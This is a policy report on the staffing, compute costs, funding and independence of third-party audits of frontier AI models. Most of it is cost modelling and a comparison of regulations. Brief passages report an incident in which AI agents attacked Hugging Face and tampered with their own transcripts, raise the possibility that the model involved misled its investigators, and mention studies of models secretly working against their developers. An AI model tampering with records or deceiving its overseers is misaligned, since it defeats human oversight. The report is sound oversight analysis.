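Some of the inputs have precedents. Stein and colleagues also assumed six firms when they estimated market concentration, and they allowed up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. Three weeks is roughly how long METR took to produce its first results on GPT-5. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a US law concentrates on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. The number of releases has the least support, and it greatly affects the estimate.

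| Change to the example | FTE | FTE with 30% added |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 89 | 116 |
| Five developers | 75 | 97 |
| Ten developers | 149 | 194 |
| Two releases a year | 50 | 65 |
| Six auditors per model audit | 50 | 65 |
| Six weeks per model audit | 168 | 218 |
| Twenty people per organisational audit | 100 | 130 |
| Full tests for one release a year; three people for one week per risk area for the other three | 35 | 46 |

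Model audits take up 88% of the working time in the example, so even doubling the organisational audit team barely changes the total, but giving minor releases a light check cuts the staff by 60%. OpenAI proposes clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. Those thresholds will largely determine how many auditors the regime needs.

Stein and colleagues also made a bottom-up estimate by asking 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work it takes to audit one model. For an industry with high criticality one to three years ahead, they estimated that 10 to 100 people would need a month for each of four kinds of test: attacks by experts in weapons and similar fields, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. Together, the four tests would take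 40 to 400 person-months per model. At 24 releases a year, that would require 87 to 873 FTE, not counting organisational audits or management. The worked example is near the bottom of this range. The estimates date from early 2024, and their tenfold spread suggests that even the people doing the work were very unsure how much would be needed.

In the example, if the government tested only for cyberattacks and weapons, it would employ about 51 of the 116 FTE, and private auditors would supply the other 65. If it treated all four risks as critical, it would employ about 102, and private firms would do only the organisational audits. These figures exclude the staff who supervise the private auditors.

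### When releases overlap

Dividing the total by 44 weeks assumes that the work arrives evenly, but developers choose their own release dates. In the example, 24 releases are each tested for three weeks, so an average of 1.6 are under test at any time. If the dates fell at random, three or more would be under test at once almost a quarter of the time.

One release takes 48 auditors, with 12 on each of the four risks. Two releases at once take 96 and three take 144, but the example budget covers only 79 model auditors. Auditors can't freely switch between teams, because a virologist can add little to a test of hacking ability. Splitting the 79 equally gives each risk area about 20 people, fewer than the 24 it needs when two releases coincide.

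A regime would need about 200 FTE in total to handle three releases at once. In quiet weeks, auditors could use some of the spare capacity to develop new tests. The regime could also handle surges, as Stein and colleagues suggest, by keeping a pool of accredited experts at universities and private firms and agreeing the contract terms in advance. The pool would only help if its members could drop their other work at short notice, so the regime would probably have to pay them a retainer.

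### Pay and recruitment

A staff of 116 is small for a government agency but more than twice METR's full-time staff. Most would have to be technical specialists. Stein and colleagues put the technical share at 70–90% at the US regulators that test aircraft and medical devices, and the same share here would mean roughly 80 to 105 people.

Organisational audits are easier to staff because experience checking a company's procedures carries over from other industries, but they still need some people who understand the models. A Michigan bill introduced in June 2025 would require the auditor to have both corporate-compliance expertise and technical expertise in model safety, according to the memo *AI Audits*.

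Stein and colleagues used salaries to measure how rare each industry's skills were. In 2024 the average salary for a deep-learning software engineer was $150,000 on one salary website and $182,000 on another, against $85,000 and $95,000 for a financial accountant. A budget based on the engineers' average would probably be too low, because frontier developers would also hire the people auditors most want and can offer them shares on top of a salary. Even METR, with its recent donations, has struggled to hire. AVERI's full budget of about $460,000 per person a year is a more cautious planning figure.

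Public bodies have less room to compete on pay. A public pay scale ties salary to grade, so an agency that wants to match an outside offer to one specialist usually needs an exemption or must give them a more senior post. OpenAI proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, get hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the government's semiconductor programme, so that it can recruit quickly and pay competitively. Khan thinks such powers would speed up hiring but wouldn't close the pay gap. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. On that budget, Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to be harder to pay for than computing power.

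Secondment, in which someone works temporarily for another employer and then returns, may offer a way around the pay scale. OpenAI's proposal includes "tours of duty" in government for experienced AI researchers. But a researcher on loan from a frontier developer has a conflict of interest when auditing that developer, and when auditing a competitor would see secrets useful to the home company. With only five or six developers to audit, these conflicts leave such a person very little to do. Secondments from universities or other government agencies avoid most of this problem, though fewer people there have worked on the largest models.

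Hiring permanent staff from developers creates a milder version of the same problem, since they may hope to return. Khan considers this revolving door nearly unavoidable. She recommends barring staff from cases in which they have an interest and requiring a waiting period before they move between auditor and developer. A long waiting period protects the audit but makes the job less attractive, so the auditor may have to pay more to fill it.

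More money won't quickly produce people who can write good tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why with a mathematical model of how tests age. A question distinguishes between models best when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. Once all the leading models can answer it, it no longer shows which is more capable, and it loses value sooner if it leaks into training data. As models improve, only a small group of experts can write questions that are hard enough, so each replacement question costs more than the last, and hiring many less expert people doesn't help much.

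The model assumes the steeply rising cost, which is plausible for subjects such as biology, where the test-writer may need to know more than the AI does. If Esposito and Zhang are right, the 30% allowance for methods and management is probably too low. Doubling it to 60% would raise the example from 116 to 143 FTE, and the extra staff would be among the hardest to find. The model also predicts that private test-makers will invest too little, since much of the benefit goes to others. This is a reason to fund test development publicly even if private auditors run the tests.

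### The case for a wholly public service

OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and also certify private assessors, who would carry out periodic technical assessments. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, questions whether the private assessors are necessary. Under its FedRAMP programme, the US government already uses accredited private firms to check the security of cloud services. This makes sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle. She argues that the government could assess frontier developers itself, because there are only about five.

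She thinks a public service could start sooner, because nobody would have to build and certify a new industry first. It would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its assessor, and keep the work close to the classified information that some tests need. She accepts that a mixture of public and private assessors would be reasonable, since the number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, but she objects to OpenAI treating the private market as a given.

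Stein and colleagues partly support Khan, since they also think there may be few enough developers for a public body to handle the audits. But on the worked example's assumptions, even five developers would need 80 model audits a year and 97 staff. Other regulators employ far more people than that, so the number is no obstacle in itself. It would be harder to hire the staff on public pay, at an agency that was also writing standards and working out how to measure new risks. Khan herself warns that new agencies often underdeliver when they have to build several first-of-their-kind functions at once. A public service would be faster only if the government gave it a narrower job.

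Brundage and colleagues prefer that private auditors do most of the auditing under public oversight. They argue that governments face structural limits that are especially severe in this field, and that private auditing stops any single institution from having too much power over AI oversight. A public auditor would be independent of the developers but not of the government. Ministers who want their country's AI companies to win, or a defence ministry that relies on a company's models, might prefer a mild report. If the government employed every qualified auditor, nobody else in the country could repeat its audits and find the mistakes.

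A wholly public service would be especially risky under the deadline in OpenAI's proposal. If CAISI did not finish an evaluation in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests either an extension of limited length or funding that rises with the number of evaluations. In the worked example, a public service with 79 model auditors would fall behind whenever two releases coincided. The government could send the extra work to private auditors it had already vetted and could appoint at short notice, provided that enough of them had clearance for the sensitive tests.

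## Estimating the compute and deciding who supplies it

An auditor also has to budget for compute. Developers charge for their models by the token, so the bill depends on how many tests the auditor runs, how long each one takes and how much the model costs. Auditors may also use a second AI model to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the tested model did. That reading costs money too:

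Compute cost = T × k × (n × p + r)

*T* is the number of tasks, *k* the number of attempts at each task, *n* the number of tokens per attempt, *p* the price per token and *r* the average cost of reading one transcript.

It is easy to underestimate *n* because a model takes many steps to finish a long task, and the software around it usually resends the whole conversation at each step. The developer therefore charges for the same text many times, though often at a discount. The surest way to find *n × p* is to run a few attempts and look at the bill.

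An auditor needs more attempts when the model succeeds less often. If the model succeeds at a task with probability *s*, the chance of seeing at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Eight attempts give a 96% chance of seeing a success if the model succeeds one time in three, but the auditor needs 29 attempts to reach 95% if it succeeds one time in ten. A criminal can keep trying, so an auditor who tries each task only once may miss an ability that matters in practice.

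### What an attempt costs

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unusually detailed costs for one set of long tests. Epoch gave five models 68 unsolved mathematical problems and asked for proofs that a computer program could check. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, which raised its total to five. Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

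The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,000 in total, about 2% of the spending. Nearly all the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Audits will often follow the same pattern, because a model stops once it completes a task but otherwise keeps going until the money runs out. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore costs much more than showing that it has one.

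Another difficulty is that unreleased models may not have a price yet. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested Astra for *FrontierMath Erdős* before OpenAI had published its prices, so they metered its spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had cost $545–572 at Astra's own prices, which would put the benchmark run at around $37,000 rather than the $20,000 that Epoch reports.

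The mistake may have affected the test as well as the bill, because Astra could check its remaining budget and paced its work using the wrong figure. An auditor can avoid this by limiting tokens instead of dollars and calculating the cost once the developer sets a price. Epoch AI (2026) still gives each new model $300 per problem, which keeps the bill predictable but buys fewer tokens from a more expensive model.

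### A worked example

Epoch's figures also give an hourly rate of about $16, since Astra's 14 successful attempts took 287 hours and cost $4,566 at its actual prices. Other kinds of work may use tokens faster or slower, but the rate is good enough for a first estimate. The example below applies it to one model audit, meaning one release tested for one kind of risk. The other inputs are assumptions.

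- Fifty tasks with eight attempts each make 400 attempts.
- An average attempt lasts eight hours and costs 8 × $16 = $128, so the testing costs $51,200.
- A quick automated read of every transcript, at $10 each, adds $4,000.
- A close read of one transcript in ten, at $300 each, adds $12,000.
- Adding 20% for trial runs and crashes brings the total to about $81,000.

| Change to the example | Cost of one model audit |
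|---|---|
| No change | $81,000 |
| One attempt per task | $10,000 |
| 29 attempts per task | $292,000 |
| Average attempt costs $560, as Epoch's failed ones did | $288,000 |
| Close read of every transcript | $210,000 |
| Tested model costs half as much per token | $50,000 |

The compute for testing a release for four kinds of risk would cost about $323,000, and for the 96 model audits in the staffing example it would cost about $7.7 million a year. Staff would still cost more, at about $376,000 per model audit for twelve auditors working three weeks, based on AVERI's cost per person and 44 working weeks a year. Cutting the number of attempts would therefore save money only on the smaller part of the budget, and would probably weaken the result more than the saving justifies.

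### The cost of reading transcripts

The $300 for a close read comes from METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Three people couldn't read all of that in six days, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total also covers the messages and some experiments.

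The investigators needed a high rate limit as well as free credits. OpenAI first let them use 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, one pass through all the transcripts would have taken almost three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The original plan allowed only two days on site, so the first limit would have left time for few passes. An agreement on free credits should therefore also state how fast the auditor can use them.

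No amount of money would have let METR query the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and cut off access even for its own researchers. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would involve running every model involved in the incident, searching the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retraining with parts of the data removed. Retraining could cost far more than reading transcripts, and the developer would have to do it or provide the machines.

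METR warned that its AI readers had much worse judgment than human researchers and found that they had missed some cases of agents tampering with their own transcripts. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, called the work a "slop-vestigation". A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

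Using another developer's model to reread a sample would be a sensible check, but OpenAI would probably refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would be easier to agree on because it could run on OpenAI's premises. Either way, the auditor would pay to have the sample read twice.

### Why cheaper tokens haven't made audits cheaper

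*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and used many more tokens to reason.

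An auditor has to test the model that the developer is about to release, so unlike most customers, it can't benefit from the first trend by switching to a cheaper model that is good enough. Suppose a set of tests costs $50,000 today. If both trends continued, running them next year would cost $5,000–10,000 on a model of today's ability, but $150,000–900,000 on next year's best model.

I would not budget on the upper figure.

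The range is wide, the data end in November 2025, and the programming test had only 21 price points. But even at the lower figure, the cost would triple in a year, so a compute budget that rises only with inflation will soon be too small.

An auditor who tightly caps the spending per task would underestimate what the model could do for a rich user, such as a foreign government. Gundlach and colleagues found that higher spending on running the models accounted for roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond, the science test.

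The cost of reading transcripts is more likely to fall, because the model that reads them doesn't have to be the newest. But METR found even GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, so an auditor should test a cheaper model on transcripts with known problems before relying on it.

### Five ways to supply compute

How to value compute depends on who supplies it. The list price is what an ordinary customer pays, while the marginal cost is what the developer gives up by processing the extra tokens. If the developer has spare machines, the marginal cost is mainly electricity and wear, and may be far below the list price. If the developer is short of capacity, it loses sales, and the marginal cost approaches the list price.

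| Source of compute | Who can cut it off | Who can see the test questions | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free API credits | The developer | The developer | Marginal cost to the developer; list price if the auditor has to replace them |
| Tests on the developer's own machines | The developer | The developer | Marginal cost |
| Grant for compute | The funder, or the developer by closing the account | The developer | List price |
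| Public computing facility | The government, or the developer by withholding the model | The auditor, and possibly the facility's operator | Running cost plus the value of other work displaced |
| Reimbursement at cost | The payer, or the developer by refusing access | The developer | Marginal cost, with outside checks |

Free credits are the quickest form of compute to arrange, but they can be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. A spending limit on each key would cap the loss.

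Running tests on the developer's own machines can be cheaper still, and it suits models that the developer won't let outsiders use. The auditor sends the tests and receives the results, but has to trust that the developer ran the right model with the right settings unless the auditor can watch the run or repeat part of it.

A grant gives the auditor its own money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for compute, which would cover fewer than three projects as expensive as the Erdős runs. A developer can't cancel such a grant, but it can still refuse access to an unreleased model. The charity also pays the developer's profit margin on every token, which is odd if the purpose is to check the developer.

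Public computing facilities can run open-weight models, but they can't run a closed model unless its developer supplies the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Their best use for now may be running an open-weight model to read transcripts, which would keep confidential material away from other developers. The auditor would need guaranteed time on the machines at short notice, because a week before a release it couldn't wait in a queue of academic projects.

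Under reimbursement at cost, a regulator or pooled fund pays the developer only what the extra computing cost it. If marginal cost were a quarter of list price, METR's $400,000 of credits would have cost OpenAI $100,000. But only the developer knows its marginal cost. A payer could roughly check the developer's claim against the price of an open-weight model of similar size, provided the developer disclosed the size of its own. Gundlach and colleagues expect open-weight prices to stay fairly close to the cost of the hardware, because any company can host the models and undercut the others.

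For compulsory audits, the law should probably require the developer to supply a fixed amount of access to the audited model, set by the regulator and provided free or at cost. The money for reading transcripts should come from someone other than the developer, so that the auditor can choose a reader from another company.

### Free access under the EU Code of Practice

The EU has gone part of the way towards such a duty. Developers of general-purpose models can follow its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Kahn, the Code says that developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give external evaluators access free of charge. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code lists what counts as adequate access, including access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety measures.

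Free access to a model should cover the tokens the auditor uses to test it. It may not cover the use of another company's model to read the transcripts, and it doesn't cover the auditor's staff wages. Unless the two sides agree on a number of tokens and a minimum speed, a developer could offer free access that is too limited for repeated attempts at long tasks.

The Code requires a developer to use outside evaluators unless its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or it has made reasonable efforts and can't secure any qualified evaluators. The second exception makes funding important, because if nobody pays to keep enough evaluators in business, developers can comply without an outside evaluation.

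The free access also does not cover every test. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to run lighter tests throughout a model's life but exempts these from the detailed standards for full evaluations. An auditor who wants to test a model during training, as Apollo Research proposes, may therefore have to negotiate for both access and compute.

### Hiding the questions from the developer

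Most of the arrangements above let the developer see the auditor's questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary API test sends them to the developer as plain text. A contract can forbid the developer from storing the questions, but the auditor has to trust that nobody stores them by accident. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, think secrecy will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

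AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google and its partners reported in August 2026, tried out a technical solution. AVERI took unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Both used an enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt the data in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure has four main steps:

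1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. The chip then signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, which both parties compare with the version they expect.
2. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the auditor uploads its questions and scoring code.
3. Each party reviews the other's code. They may hide secret parts, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
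4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing needed for secrecy at under 5%, but they cite a 2023 NVIDIA article, not a measurement from the trial. Tinfoil (2026), which sells private AI computing, measured about 7–11% in ordinary use. The overhead rose to 33–38% with a tool for inspecting the model's internal activity, because the tool switches off a shortcut that reduces traffic over the encrypted link between processor and graphics chip. Secrecy would therefore add more computing to deeper audits.

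Even the higher figure is affordable. On the $51,200 of testing in the worked example, 5% is about $2,600 and 38% is about $19,500. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, though they don't publish what these cost. If two lawyers and two engineers each spent two weeks on them, this would cost about $84,000 at AVERI's cost per person, slightly more than all the compute in the example. A standard contract and reusable, already reviewed code would save more than faster chips. According to MINT Lab, the secure computation took just over a minute in OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic, though that trial used only a tiny old model and five questions.

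The Gemini trial didn't fully remove the need to trust Google. Rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the fingerprint. The model fitted on a single graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues have yet to try a setup with many chips working together, which the largest models need.

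The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off. A developer that pays for the machine can't read the questions but can still end the test. A public computing facility could host the enclave instead, so that neither side could stop a test that was going badly for it. The facility would need suitable chips, and the developer would have to agree to send its encrypted weights there.

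## When the developer hires and pays its own auditor

Most companies choose and pay their own financial auditors. For AI, direct payment is also the quickest arrangement to set up, because it doesn't require a new fund, tax or public body. Funding grows with demand, since a developer that releases more models buys more audits. Taxpayers pay only for any supervision the government adds.

The developers can afford to pay for their own audits. In the staffing example, ten people spend eight weeks auditing how one developer is run, which comes to about $840,000 at AVERI's cost per person. That is 0.17% of $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest developers earn far more.

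The main objection is that the auditor needs repeat business. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, quotes evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

### The audits that Illinois will require

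Illinois has made direct payment by the developer the default for compulsory audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, made Illinois the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires certain developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance. The requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

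The auditor mainly has to check whether the developer has written, published and followed a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor does not have to test a model. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could reveal that the developer has a framework but does not follow it.

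Under the rules on independence, neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. According to the local news outlet Rewind 93.5, lawmakers clarified the qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

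The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly be excluded, but it is less clear whether a consulting firm that earns large sums helping its clients use the developer's products would be. The Act also sets no limit on how long a developer can keep the same auditor, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year.

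The developer also controls publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The auditor has no stated right to publish anything or to contest a redaction.

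A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty would be little more than the estimated cost of the audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known developer more than the fine.

### Platform audits in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to undergo an audit every year at their own expense. Large accounting firms did many of the first audits, and the platforms published the reports in late 2024.

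| | Illinois | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Banned |
| Other business with the auditor | No "financial interest" on either side | No non-audit services on the audited matters for 12 months before or after |
| Longest time with one auditor | No limit | Ten consecutive years |
| What the authorities receive | Redacted report | Full report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

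The DSA gives auditors more protection and regulators more information, but the platform still selects the auditor. Neither law requires the report to state the fee. If audits became cheaper, outsiders would struggle to tell whether auditors had become more efficient or were doing less. Adding the fee and the number of hours worked to each report would take almost no effort.

### Anthropic and Accenture

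A developer that pays its auditor directly can arrange an audit quickly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Six days later, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and examine whether the models behave as intended.

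Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year from each company, enough to employ about 430 people at AVERI's rate per person. The companies have described this as investment in capacity, so some of it may pay for training and tools instead of audits. But $1 billion is about fourteen times what METR raised in its record six months.

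Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that the two companies' press releases on the evaluation work did not address this conflict.

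Anthropic prefers pooled or government funding in the long term. That would remove Accenture's reason to protect its evaluation fee, but Accenture would still want Claude to sell.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted embedded evaluators to meet at least three conditions: no frontier developer should own or govern them, they should have no other significant business with a frontier developer, and their payment should not depend on their findings. On a plain reading, Accenture fails the second condition.

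Accenture's work for Anthropic is not exclusive, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that it will evaluate other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fees. But if Accenture also sold services based on those clients' models, it would still have the conflict of interest that comes from selling services based on models it evaluates.

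METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access, that SecureBio was also an evaluator, and that Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

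This is a much stronger right to publish than OpenAI's contract excerpts give. But METR works unpaid, so its agreement is weak evidence of what a paid auditor could obtain. METR and Accenture could usefully examine the same safeguards separately and publish both results.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the disputed dismissals in autumn 2026, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with safety assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

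ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different job for each firm. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models as they train to help find faults, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Goodfire's work sounds useful, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

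OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders employee-level access. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has also disclosed that its assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on a pre-approved list. After the dismissals, employees may be afraid to make that first contact.

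OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

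In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators receive whatever access they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should have to explain to them. The paper also recommends continuous access and a detailed public report at least every quarter.

### Does the payer change the result?

Credit ratings provide some of the best evidence, because two agencies changed who paid them at different times. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

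When Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds likely to bring S&P larger fees and in bonds of lower credit quality. Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, since an issuer that pays may also share more information. But better information would not obviously raise ratings more for the bonds with the largest fees.

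This conflict of interest is worse when the auditor has room for judgement. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans divided into safer and riskier slices. A leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger slice than its own model supported, and the bundles where the gap was largest later suffered the worst downgrades. An AI auditor decides for itself how hard to test a system before concluding that a dangerous ability is absent. There is no established model to check that decision against, so leniency would be hard to spot afterwards.

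Research on factory audits has similar findings. Many clothing and electronics brands have working conditions at their suppliers inspected, and either the brand or the supplier pays. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, when the same individual auditor had visited before, and when the team had less experience or training.

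The researchers could count only the violations that were reported, not all those that occurred, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, avoids the problem of differing factories, but it changed both who chose the auditor and who paid.

Studies of financial audits are less consistent. Two 2002 papers examined whether auditors were more lenient with clients who also bought other services from them. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, found that clients who spent relatively more on other services were more likely to narrowly meet profit forecasts and showed more signs of adjusting their accounts to do so. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, looked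 at financially distressed companies and found no significant link between these fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might fail.

The difference may come from what the researchers measured. An auditor who fails to warn about a company that then collapses can expect lawsuits and embarrassment, but leniency on a single accounting estimate will probably go unnoticed. If so, AI auditors would face the most pressure in the many small decisions about scope and wording, and would be least likely to hide a clear and imminent danger.

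In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was very important to the partners in Houston who handled the account. A cap on an auditor's income from developers, such as FAR.AI's, would therefore not be enough if the people running the audit were paid or promoted for keeping the client.

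### Licensed auditors in competition

Some people think governments can make it work for developers to pay their auditors directly. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, has a similar plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers that joined would choose and pay a licensed IVO and receive some protection from liability.

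Competition is supposed to improve the auditing. An IVO with better tests or faster methods would win clients. The government could focus on defining acceptable risk instead of keeping up with each new model. Freedman sees the licence as the protection against leniency. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff".

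In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that even licensed auditors would go easy on the developers that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified credit rating agencies to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. An agency that insisted on strict ratings would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

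Scholl expects IVOs to apply the minimum standard and compete on speed and price. He argues that someone buying a house wants a strict fire inspector, but a company buying AI may prefer a lenient IVO if it gets more features and other people bear most of the risk. He also notes that in Fathom's version, unlike Hadfield and Clark's, an IVO can't penalize a developer without giving up its own fee.

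Credit ratings provide evidence for his view of competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from Moody's and S&P. The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had grown more, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. The agencies were competing for the issuers' business. An insurer that had to pay for an AI developer's accidents would have good reason to prefer a strict auditor, so competition might work better if insurers chose the auditors.

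The threat of losing a licence is weak if the government can't tell a bad auditor from a good one until there is an accident. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year with a strict auditor and a 1% chance with a lenient one. If each auditor covers three developers for five years, the strict auditor has a 93% chance of seeing no catastrophes and the lenient one has an 86% chance, so both will probably have clean records.

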